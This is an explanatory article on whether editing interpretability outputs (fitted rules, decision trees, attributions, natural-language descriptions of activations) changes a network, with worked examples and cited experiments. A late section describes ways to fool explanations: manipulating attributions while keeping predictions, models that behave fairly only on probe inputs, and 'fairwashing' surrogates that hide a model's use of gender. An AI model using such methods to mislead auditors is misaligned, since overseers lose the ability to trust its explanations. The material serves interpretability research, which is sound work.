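# Does editing an extracted explanation change the underlying network's behaviour?

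## What an extracted explanation is and what an edit to it can reach

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that produces human-readable accounts of trained neural networks. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so nobody has written down the rules by which it turns an input into an output, and the people who build, use or regulate it often want to read those rules. Researchers have extracted decision trees, short texts, labelled diagrams and claims about where a network stores a given fact. Someone who finds an unwanted rule in such an account might edit it in the hope of changing the network too. Whether the network changes depends on how the account relates to the network's internal workings.

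### Inside a trained network

A network does its arithmetic in layers. In each layer the computer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of other numbers, adds a constant to each result, and usually applies a simple non-linear function, for example one that turns negative values into zero. The core step is

output = W × input + bias

The entries of W and the bias are weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples, after which they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and they vary with the input. Changing a weight therefore changes the network for every later input, while changing an activation affects a single run.

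Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both blocks take their input from the residual stream and add their output to it, so the stream after the last layer is a plain sum:

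final stream = token embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

The embedding is the token's initial vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the stream a convenient place to look for explanations and to intervene.

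### Kinds of explanation

An extracted explanation is any readable account derived from a trained network (the target network). Six kinds come up repeatedly.

- Fitted rules are if-then rules or decision trees that someone trains to reproduce the network's outputs.
- Written descriptions put the content of an activation into ordinary prose.
- Replacement models are transparent models that stand in for the network or for part of it.
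- Labelled features are directions in activation space with a human-readable name attached, often found with a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features).
- Locations are claims that a particular component holds a fact or causes a piece of behaviour, which researchers call localisation.
- Weight components are pieces of the network's own weights with a function assigned to them. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, split each attention head into a part that determines which tokens it draws on and a part that determines what it passes along.

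Fitted rules and replacement models are surrogates, which are separate, simpler models fitted to imitate the target network or part of it. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method, which is to run the network on a set of inputs, record the labels it produces, and train a decision tree on those labels. They warn that the surrogate is distinct from the model it imitates.

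The warning matters whenever someone edits an explanation. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank that approves applicants who are over 30, earn more than 50,000 and hold a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. The rule is easy to update, but a model trained on the old decisions may go on rejecting applicants between 26 and 30. The same is true of text explanations and feature labels. Renaming a feature from "anger" to "joy" changes its catalogue entry without changing the network.

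An edit to an extracted explanation can affect the target network only if a further step, the mapping back, turns it into a change to the network's inputs, training data, activations or weights. Weight components come closest to being an exception because they are already part of the network, but even then someone has to overwrite the weights themselves, not just a diagram of them.

### Four routes back to the network

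There are four ways to make an edit to an extracted explanation affect the network's behaviour. Wrapping the network's inputs or outputs and changing its activations last only until someone switches them off. Retraining the network and changing its weights directly are permanent, in the sense that they change the saved network.

Daly and colleagues wrap the model in a program that stores the edited rule next to the original one. Suppose an applicant aged 28 meets the new rule but not the old one, and the model rejects the application. The program raises the age on the application to a value above 30 and queries the model again. If the model now approves, the bank receives an approval. All the other entries stay the same, so the result still depends on how the model treats everything the rule leaves out. The model's weights never change, so without the wrapper the 28-year-old is rejected again.

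Retraining applies the edit through training examples. The bank could relabel its old cases to fit the new age limit, or generate new ones, and train the model again. *FROTE* (2022) automates a version of this by adding training examples chosen to fit a set of feedback rules. Its experiments simulate user feedback by altering rules extracted from a model, for instance by reversing a comparison, so the feedback is literally an edited explanation. Retraining gives the editor the least direct control over the result, because the training procedure determines which weights change.

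An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's activations or weights, made to see how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the common ways to change an activation while the network runs, which are to set it to zero, replace it with one from another run, scale it, or add a chosen vector to it. Adding a vector to shift the output is called steering. The survey describes these changes as transient and reversible, unlike updates to the weights, which persist. An edited description can also be used for steering. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a second model to convert a description back into an activation. They convert both the original and the edited description, and the difference between the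 two results is the vector to add.

The fourth route overwrites weights directly. This change is permanent and steering is temporary, but the two are more alike mathematically than that difference suggests. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding a vector v with strength m to a layer's output is the same as replacing the layer's bias with bias + m·v, since the layer computes W × input + bias + m·v either way. Changing the table W also shifts the layer's output, but by an amount that depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between steering and weight changes, but it holds only to first order, so it may fail when the changes are large.

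Even a permanent edit to the weights may not change behaviour permanently, because later training can remove its effect while leaving the edit almost intact. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, found a direction associated with short answers and amplified it in the weights of five language models. When asked for a very brief summary, the models' average answer fell from 107.8 tokens to 60.7. The researchers then trained the edited models further on ordinary example answers. The three Llama models stayed as brief as the edit had made them or became briefer. Qwen3-14B, which the edit had cut from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, rose back to 26.8, and SOLAR-10.7B went from 72.1 to 128.2, slightly above its length before the edit. These two models lost most or all of the edit's effect, even though the extra training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the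 weight edit in any run.

### Fidelity

The standard measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity: how closely its outputs match the target network's on a given set of inputs. For a network f that outputs a probability and a surrogate g, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the lack of it as

D = average of (g(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution

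Lower D means higher fidelity. Another common form is R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

Both formulas depend on the choice of inputs, and a good average can hide poor agreement in some regions. Burger fitted simple surrogates around 50 points where a small classifier was close to undecided. Mean disagreement was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods but 0.109 near the points the surrogates were meant to explain. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. R² was about 0.65 in the middle 80 per cent of the income range but 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

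Better fitting can narrow gaps like these, but it cannot supply a mapping from the surrogate back to the network, because both formulas contain only outputs. Burger counts it as an advantage that the measure needs no access to the network's internals. But this also means that even a perfect score does not show someone who wants to edit the network which weight or activation corresponds to a given part of the surrogate.

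### A network with two weights

For example, a network takes two numbers, a and b, and computes f = 2a + b. In all the available data, b equals a. A surrogate fitted using only a is g = 3a. On the data, f also equals 3a, so D is 0 and R² is 1, the highest fidelity possible.

The same person now decides that a should have no influence and edits the 3 in the surrogate to 0. The edited surrogate predicts 0, but the network still returns 3a because nobody has changed it.

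The natural way to apply this edit to the network is to set its own weight on a to zero. The network then computes b, which equals a in the data, so its output falls to a third of what it was, whereas the edited explanation predicted zero. The surrogate's coefficient of 3 combined the network's weights of 2 on a and 1 on b, which the data could not distinguish because a and b were always equal. A surrogate g = 3b would have fitted equally well, and the editor would then have changed the weight on b instead.

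Inputs in real data are rarely so perfectly tied together, but correlated inputs are common and cause the same trouble. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then explained the model with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. One standard way of computing them gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with inputs the model uses, even though changing a patient's body mass index cannot change the model's output. On loan data, Chen and colleagues replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values. The predicted risk of default fell far more when the ranking came from a variant of Shapley values that breaks the correlations between inputs.

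Interpretations of a network's internal parts can be ambiguous in the same way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine an English-to-Spanish translator whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no men in other professions. A neuron that leads to the masculine article "el" could then represent "doctor" or "male", since every example fits both readings. Someone who removes the neuron to correct a bias about professions may instead remove the translator's ordinary handling of gender.

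The result is rougher for large language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven of them in pairs on yes-or-no questions about short passages, treating one model in each pair as a surrogate for the other. The median r² between the two models' outputs was 0.72, but it was only 0.45 between the changes in those outputs when single sentences were deleted from the prompt. Some of that gap arises because both models tend to answer correctly. Among the questions that both answered correctly, r² was higher for the changes than for the outputs. Matching outputs are therefore some evidence of matching causes, but the match is too loose to rely on when planning an edit.

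A stricter kind of fidelity takes the intervention into account. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines it by choosing an input and an intervention I on the explanation, translating I into an intervention ω(I) on the network, running both, and scoring their disagreement between 0 and 1. Fidelity is 1 minus the average disagreement. The translation ω is a mapping back, so the score measures the explanation and the mapping together. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) similarly requires a rule to keep matching the model after an intervention that preserves only the components the rule mentions. By this standard, g = 3a paired with "set the weight on a to zero" fails, even though it scores perfectly on undisturbed data.

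### Three questions about an edit

After an edit, we can ask whether any of the network's behaviour changes, whether the behaviour predicted to change does, and whether anything else changes. An edit with few other effects has high locality. People often combine these questions into "did the edit work", but the network with two weights shows why they need separate answers.

On the data, the edited surrogate predicts an output of zero. At a = 0 it predicts no change, because 3a is already 0 there. The input a = 0, b = 1, for which the original network returns 1, can therefore be used to test for side effects.

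| What someone does | Network then computes | Output when b = a (prediction: 0) | Output at a = 0, b = 1 (prediction: still 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the surrogate only | 2a + b | 3a | 1 |
| Wraps the input, feeding in 0 for a | b | a | 1 |
| Retrains towards 0 on the old inputs | 0.5a − 0.5b | 0 | −0.5 |
| Zeroes the activation 2a during one run | b, in that run | a | 1 |
| Sets the weight on a to 0 | b | a | 1 |
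| Sets both weights to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The retraining row follows from gradient descent, the usual training method. Because a and b are equal in every example, each step lowers both weights by the same amount, and training stops when the weights sum to zero. Starting from 2 and 1, they end at 0.5 and −0.5.

No change in the table produces the predicted zero without also changing the output at the test input. The changes that preserve the output at the test input leave at least a third of the old output in place. A weight of −1 on a would satisfy both columns, because the network would then compute b − a, which is 0 when b equals a and 1 at the test input. But the editor can't work out that weight from g = 3a alone, because doing so requires the network's weight on b, an input that the surrogate does not contain.

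## Editing rules or decision trees fitted to a network

The surrogate g = 3a has a single coefficient, but in practice people mostly read and edit decision trees and sets of if-then rules. The numbers in these have no obvious counterpart in the network either. A bank may find "age > 30" in a rule fitted to its loan model, but none of the model's weights has to equal 30, and the effect of age may depend on hundreds of weights at once. Methods that act on an edited rule therefore tend to build a new network from the rule, or change the inputs or the training, rather than edit the existing weights directly.

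### Fitting a tree to a network's predictions

Training a decision tree on a network's recorded predictions takes very little extra work. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, does it in a few lines of Python. The tree-learning algorithm tries many thresholds on each input and keeps the one that leaves the purest groups. A common measure is Gini impurity:

impurity of a group = sum over labels c of p_c × (1 − p_c)

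Here p_c is the share of the group with label c. A group with only approvals has impurity 0, and an even mix of approvals and rejections has impurity 0.5. The algorithm then splits each group again, and each path from the top of the finished tree to a final group gives an if-then rule.

Suppose the network rejects applicants aged 24, 27 and 29 and approves those aged 32, 38 and 45. Any threshold between 29 and 32 separates the two groups, so a rule with a threshold of 30 partly reflects a gap in the sample. This imprecision matters when a program has to use the threshold to change the network's answer.

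Yuan and colleagues list three methods that extracted trees from trained networks: TREPAN, which dates from the 1990s, and the later RxREN and DeepRED. Bastani and colleagues then introduced a method that works for any kind of model. The main obstacle has been the size of the trees. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023) note in *DeforestVis* that trees fitted to image-recognition networks can have hundreds of levels. Their tool, also called DeforestVis, combines decision stumps, which are trees with a single split, in a weighted vote. On data about benign and malignant tumours, 11 stumps reproduced all of the target model's predictions and three reproduced more than 97 per cent.

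DeforestVis also lets users override a rule. In one worked example, the user raises a threshold on cell shape from 0.15 to 0.25, which moves a group of benign cases to the correct side of the split. The edit does not change the target model. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues write that "our current approach does not include this feedback mechanism" for carrying edits back to the model, and they call this an important and generally unaddressed challenge. Without such a mechanism, a user's edit can make the surrogate a worse description of the model, a risk that *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) also points out.

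### Replacing the network with the edited tree

One way round the problem is to stop using the original network. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, built a system called CoExplain that fits a tree to a network, lets the user edit the tree, and converts the result into a new network. Each test in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". For the test "age > 30" the first neuron computes

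σ(age − 30)

where σ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to 1. To combine two conditions with values p and q, a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1. If the user changes 30 to 26, the bias of the first neuron changes from −30 to −26. The edit to the explanation is then an edit to a weight, but only because CoExplain built the network from the tree. Whatever the original network had learned and the tree left out is gone.

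Chen and colleagues tested the system with 43 participants on income, house-price and heart-disease data. They trained the networks on one part of each dataset and gave participants a guideline rule fitted to another part, to give them a reason to disagree with the model. Among participants who could only read the decision tree, the network's accuracy on the second part was 49.5 per cent. Manual editing raised it to 71.4 per cent, and editing with automatic suggestions to 75.7 per cent, although the overall effect of the type of interface was not statistically significant. The edits clearly carried over to the new network, but accuracy on the original part fell from 78.9 per cent to 59.8 per cent with manual editing and 69.9 per cent with automatic suggestions. The trees had matched the networks on about 97 per cent of cases, and the small differences in fidelity between them did not predict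 how well an edit turned out.

### Changing the input: the overlay

The overlay of Daly and colleagues keeps the original model and changes the applications it receives. Besides the original rule R and the edited rule R′, the program stores a transformation T that it infers from the difference. In the loan example R requires an age over 30 and R′ an age over 26, with the same conditions on income and education. The transformation has to meet this condition:

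x satisfies R′ exactly when T(x) satisfies R

For this edit, T is "if age is above 26 and at most 30, set it to 31", where 31 is the old threshold of 30 plus a default margin of 1. An application from a 28-year-old who meets the other conditions then goes through five steps.

1. The program queries the model, which rejects the application.
2. The program looks for stored edits that match the model's explanation. This applicant never satisfied R, so that search can miss the relevant edit, and the program goes on to check the other stored rules.
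3. It finds that the applicant satisfies R′, which calls for approval.
4. It applies T, which changes the age to 31, and queries the unchanged model again.
5. It returns the model's new answer if the bank treats the edit as a soft constraint. If the bank treats it as a hard constraint, the program returns an approval whatever the model's answer.

With the soft version, the model can still reject the applicant for other reasons, such as large debts, but the surrogate's errors also affect this version. If the model's real cut-off for such applicants is 33, changing the age to 31 won't change the decision. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that the rule's thresholds only approximate the model's boundaries, and they suggest that a program could instead search for the smallest change that flips the model's answer.

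They tested the overlay on four public datasets of 569 to 45,211 cases, covering tic-tac-toe, banknotes, breast cancer and a bank's marketing campaign. The underlying model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. They used rules learned from the full dataset in place of a user's edits. Between retrainings, the soft overlay was more accurate than the model alone. It usually beat the hard overlay too, except on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules decide the outcome and the model has little to add.

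The soft overlay did badly when the model had very little training data. Daly and colleagues trained a model on 2 per cent of the data and compared the overlays with a model that they retrained after every ten newly labelled cases. The retrained model soon overtook the soft overlay. The hard overlay soon overtook the retrained model, but it had an advantage because its rules came from all of the data, apparently including the test cases. The soft overlay's failure is more informative. Moving an input across the old threshold does not produce the answer that the user wants if the model's behaviour is too far from the edited rule.

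### Changing the training data: FROTE

*FROTE* describes the overlay as a patch, and warns that a model with many such patches becomes hard to maintain. It retrains the model on added examples instead, and tries to minimise

J = sum over rules of (share of cases the rule covers × average disagreement with the rule) + (share of cases no rule covers × average error on them)

The first part measures whether the retrained model follows the edited rules, and the last part measures whether it still performs well elsewhere. In the loan example, FROTE can begin by relabelling old rejections that satisfy the new rule. It then creates artificial applicants. It picks a real case that the rule covers, picks one of that case's five nearest neighbours that the rule also covers, and places a new case between them:

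new value = x + u × (x′ − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

FROTE could combine a 27-year-old who earns 60,000 and a 29-year-old who earns 70,000 into a new case, a 28-year-old who earns 65,000, with the label "approve". For categorical inputs, such as occupation, it takes the most common value among the neighbours. If too few cases in the data fit the rule, FROTE temporarily drops some of the rule's conditions to find starting points, but the new cases must still satisfy the full rule.

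FROTE adds a batch of such cases, retrains the model and recalculates J. It keeps the batch if J has fallen and discards it otherwise. In the experiments, the loop ran for at most 200 rounds, and the artificial cases were limited to about half the size of the original data. The limit on artificial cases matters because, beyond some point, adding more harms the model's performance on other cases more than it improves agreement with the rule.

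The experiments covered eight datasets and three types of model: logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and LightGBM (which adds up many small trees). Artificial cases helped most when the original data contained no examples that the new rules covered. The size of the effect varied widely. For logistic regression on wine-quality data, agreement with the edited rules rose by 0.354 on average, while the F1 score on other cases fell by 0.023. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.) For a random forest on breast-cancer data, agreement rose by 0.002 and F1 did not change.

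*FROTE* also directly compares its method with the overlay, using three edited rules at a time and 50 runs. The table gives the average change in 1 − J, so higher is better. The task in the Adult dataset is to predict income from census records.

| Dataset | Model | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | 0.030 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.001 | −0.215 | 0.041 |
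| Breast cancer | LightGBM | 0.006 | −0.207 | 0.033 |
| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | 0.001 | −0.158 | 0.014 |
| Mushrooms | Random forest | 0.001 | −0.153 | 0.009 |
| Mushrooms | LightGBM | −0.017 | −0.150 | 0.009 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | 0.025 |
| Adult | Random forest | 0.114 | −0.121 | 0.036 |
| Adult | LightGBM | 0.102 | −0.018 | 0.240 |

FROTE did best in eight of the nine rows. The exception is the random forest on Adult, where the soft overlay gained about three times as much, although the paper's text reports that FROTE did best on every dataset. On breast cancer and mushrooms, the soft overlay had almost no effect in most rows. The simulated edits had often moved the rules far from the model's behaviour, so small changes to the input rarely flipped its prediction. The hard overlay enforced the rules but did much worse on the other cases. On the mushroom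 data, it raised agreement by about 0.2 but lowered F1 on those other cases by about 0.17.

Part of that loss may arise because the two methods interpret an edit differently. Suppose the bank raises the age limit from 26 to 30. The overlay treats the change as withdrawing approval from a 28-year-old who met the old rule, and the hard version returns a rejection. FROTE receives only the new rule, which covers applicants over 30, and its objective scores the 28-year-old against the original labels. Making FROTE reject that applicant requires a second rule. The difference disappears for the change from 30 to 26, because everyone who met the old rule also meets the new one.

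Neither method's published tests included a neural network with hidden layers. Both methods treat the model as a black box, so they should work with such a network in principle, but retraining a large one up to 200 times would take a lot of compute.

### Penalising a wrong explanation

Users can also correct explanations of single predictions. These explanations are usually attributions, which score each input's influence on the output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes explanatory interactive learning. The system shows the user a case with its prediction and attribution, the user marks inputs that should not have mattered, and the system retrains the model. In the paper's example, a network classifies a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background, and the user marks the snow.

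An early version of the procedure, CAIPI, makes several copies of the picture, randomises the marked region in each and adds the copies to the training data with the correct label. Later versions leave the data alone and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The "right for the right reasons" loss includes a penalty for explanation error, weighted by λ. This error grows with the influence that the attribution assigns to the marked inputs. Training can reduce it by changing the network's weights, so the user's correction does affect the network.

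In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) applied the penalty to networks that analyse plants from hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. According to Teso and colleagues, the penalty stopped the networks from relying on features that predicted the right answer for irrelevant reasons.

A more controlled test gave weaker results. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that often revealed the answer during training: a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole image. At test time they assigned the shortcuts at random, so a network that relied on them lost accuracy. The outline of the garment served as the correct explanation.

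Penalties on the attributions increased the share that fell inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Even that figure is biased upward, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same randomised test images. Using the outlines to create training data worked better, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The most effective method, training on the garment with everything else removed, helped most against the coloured square and against backgrounds strongly tied to the answer. These methods helped less against the tint, which also covers the garment.

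In one setting, combining all these methods raised accuracy and moved the attributions onto the garment, but the attributions became less accurate at identifying which parts of the image affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that training had changed the explanation more than the behaviour.

Many attributions use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in an input. Suppose a loan model rejects everyone up to the age of 30 and approves everyone older, with an abrupt step between the two. At 28 and at 35, the gradient with respect to age is zero, so a penalty on those gradients is also zero, even though age alone decides both cases.

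Even if a penalty removes the influence of age, the network may not behave as intended, because it could rely instead on years of employment, which rises with age. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that penalising a model for wrong reasons does not necessarily teach it the right ones. An older study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), is consistent with this. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks with masks that marked the features experts considered important. Accuracy improved when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the attributions had moved towards the marked features.

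### Changing the explanation and keeping the predictions

Other researchers have separated explanations from behaviour on purpose. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained three standard image networks further so that their attribution maps changed radically while their accuracy held. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) gives the general form of the quantity that such training minimises:

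α × (fooling loss) + (1 − α) × (difference from the original outputs)

The fooling loss falls as the explanation gets closer to the one the manipulator wants, and α sets the balance between the two aims. The manipulation does change the weights, producing a different network that behaves almost identically to the original but has a different explanation.

Changing the input can have the same effect without changing the weights. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) altered images too slightly for people to notice, which changed the attributions dramatically but left the predicted probabilities the same. Their method needs only the model's predictions and explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the geometry behind earlier attacks of this kind. Many networks use only sums and a function that turns negative values into zero, so their output consists of flat pieces joined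 at edges, like a folded sheet of paper. A small change to the input that crosses an edge barely changes the output but abruptly changes its slope, which is what gradient-based attributions measure.

Surrogates are open to manipulation too. Some methods explain a single prediction by querying the model on artificial inputs close to the real one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers work by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model to discriminate on real cases but behave acceptably on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. With rules and trees, the manipulator does not have to alter the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes "fairwashing", in which someone fits a surrogate that closely matches an unfair model's decisions but gives fair-looking reasons for them. A lender could present rules about income and debt that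 match most of the decisions of a model that also uses gender. The review cites a proof that publishing the model's predictions does not prevent this as long as auditors rely on such explanations and do not inspect the model.

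## Editing a written description of a network's internal state

A written description can cover as little as one activation at one token of one text, while a rule fitted to a network covers many inputs. Steering with edited descriptions relies on natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. An NLA translates an activation into English and back.

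Most earlier methods translated in only one direction, from activations to text or from text to activations. Pan and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about activations, while HyperSteer trained one to turn a written prompt into a steering vector. In *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, researchers at EleutherAI tried to make written explanations part of the network. They approximated a feed-forward block with a wider one in which few neurons are active at a time, generated an explanation for each neuron, and had a language model predict the neuron's activation from its explanation. Working independently of Anthropic, Chalnev developed a method for translating activations into text and back, described in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

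### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target network. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the verbaliser writes a few short paragraphs.

The second model, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs. It is a copy of the target network cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a final linear step that outputs a vector of the right size. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

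L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation scaled to length 1, z is the description, R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and the double bars denote vector length. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

L does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries. During later training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting from ordinary prose. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers came to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

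The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. This is R² applied to vectors, so a score of 0 means no better than always returning the average. The summaries alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Like fidelity, FVE depends on the inputs. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The NLA's FVE was 0.63 on web pages and chats but only 0.30 on the model's reasoning about mathematics problems.

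### From an edited description to a steering vector

The reconstructor provides the mapping back. An edit goes through six steps.

1. The verbaliser describes the activation h at a chosen token.
2. The editor rewrites part of the description.
3. The reconstructor converts the original and the edited description into vectors.
4. A program subtracts the first vector from the second, which gives Δ = R(edited) − R(original).
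5. It rescales Δ to a chosen multiple α of the length of h.
6. It adds the result to the residual stream at the same token and layer, and the network continues its run.

The full formula is

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5. The reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.7) for the original description and (0.8, 0.5) for the edited one, so Δ is (0.2, −0.2). With α = 0.5, the program adds a vector of length 2.5 in the direction of Δ, about (1.77, −1.77), and the new activation is (4.77, 2.23).

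Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes the errors they share. Scaled to length 1, h is (0.6, 0.8), so the second number in the first reconstruction was 0.1 too low. If the second reconstruction has the same error, the two cancel. But rescaling the difference discards its size, so even an edit that barely changes the reconstruction produces a full-length vector, whose direction may be mostly noise.

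### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the procedure on a couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the activation contained a plan for the rhyme.

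The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting vector only at the line break. Once α reached 0.5, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

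Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, rescaled to the activation's original length. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA trained at the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. The layer may therefore explain part of the difference, although they also suggest that the plan could be spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction was too imprecise.

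The rhyme test shows that the vector affects the output, but it is weak evidence that the description had identified a plan. Both "mouse" and "house" appear in the edited text, so the vector might make those words more likely wherever it is added.

### Changing a reward to a penalty

The second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number, and the user asked for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, without mentioning the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

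The NLA's descriptions described the reward most clearly at the closing bracket of the line of code. The researchers edited the descriptions there, changing statements that even numbers earn a reward into statements that they earn a penalty. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions, added the average at that one token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The share of odd answers rose more than it did with random vectors, and every answer was still a number.

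This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit did not insert the desired answer. A vector that promoted the word "penalty" would not by itself produce 37 instead of 42. The choice of number could change only if the network combined the altered information about the reward with the user's request. The comparison with random vectors also makes it unlikely that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect.

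But the model also gives an odd number when it has no information about a reward. A vector that erased the reward from the activation without adding a penalty would therefore have the same effect as a successful edit. A random vector is a poor control for this, since it is unlikely to point in the direction that removes the reward. The model's preference for even numbers also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate on the public version of Opus 4.6.

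A test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, shows how much the choice of control can matter. The model had to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. It answered 561, and the NLA's description referred to Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. Researchers rewrote the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours, and the steered model gave the correct answer, 6. They then tested 65 problems that looked suitable for this kind of correction. The vector from a problem's own edited description corrected 11 of them and a vector from another problem corrected 10, so many of these wrong answers were apparently easy to change regardless of what the edit was about.

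### Edits that push in both directions

Vitenko used a design that rules out more of these alternatives. Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before it answers and often starts a paragraph with "Wait" or another sign of doubt. Vitenko took 200 of its correct solutions and chose two paragraph breaks in each, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph that began with "Wait". The last paragraph of each NLA description predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a prediction either of doubt or that the solution would continue. Vitenko then added the resulting vector once at low strength (α = 0.25) and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

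| Vector added at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the "doubt" edit | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the "continue" edit | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

One edit made doubt more common and the other made it less common. A general disturbance could explain either change alone, but not easily both. The effects are modest, however, and even after the "continue" edit, the model still expressed doubt in roughly three quarters of the cases where it had been about to. Vitenko kept the vectors weak because stronger ones suppressed doubt even when they came from control edits.

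The "continue" edit also worked on a larger scale. Vitenko applied it at 35 places in one solution, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8 per cent fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Random vectors of the same strength did not shorten the answers on the sets where Vitenko tested them. On competition problems accuracy fell by 7 points, probably in part because the vector also suppressed necessary checks. Asking the model to be concise instead reduced the number of tokens on GSM8K by 34.9 per cent with no clear loss of accuracy.

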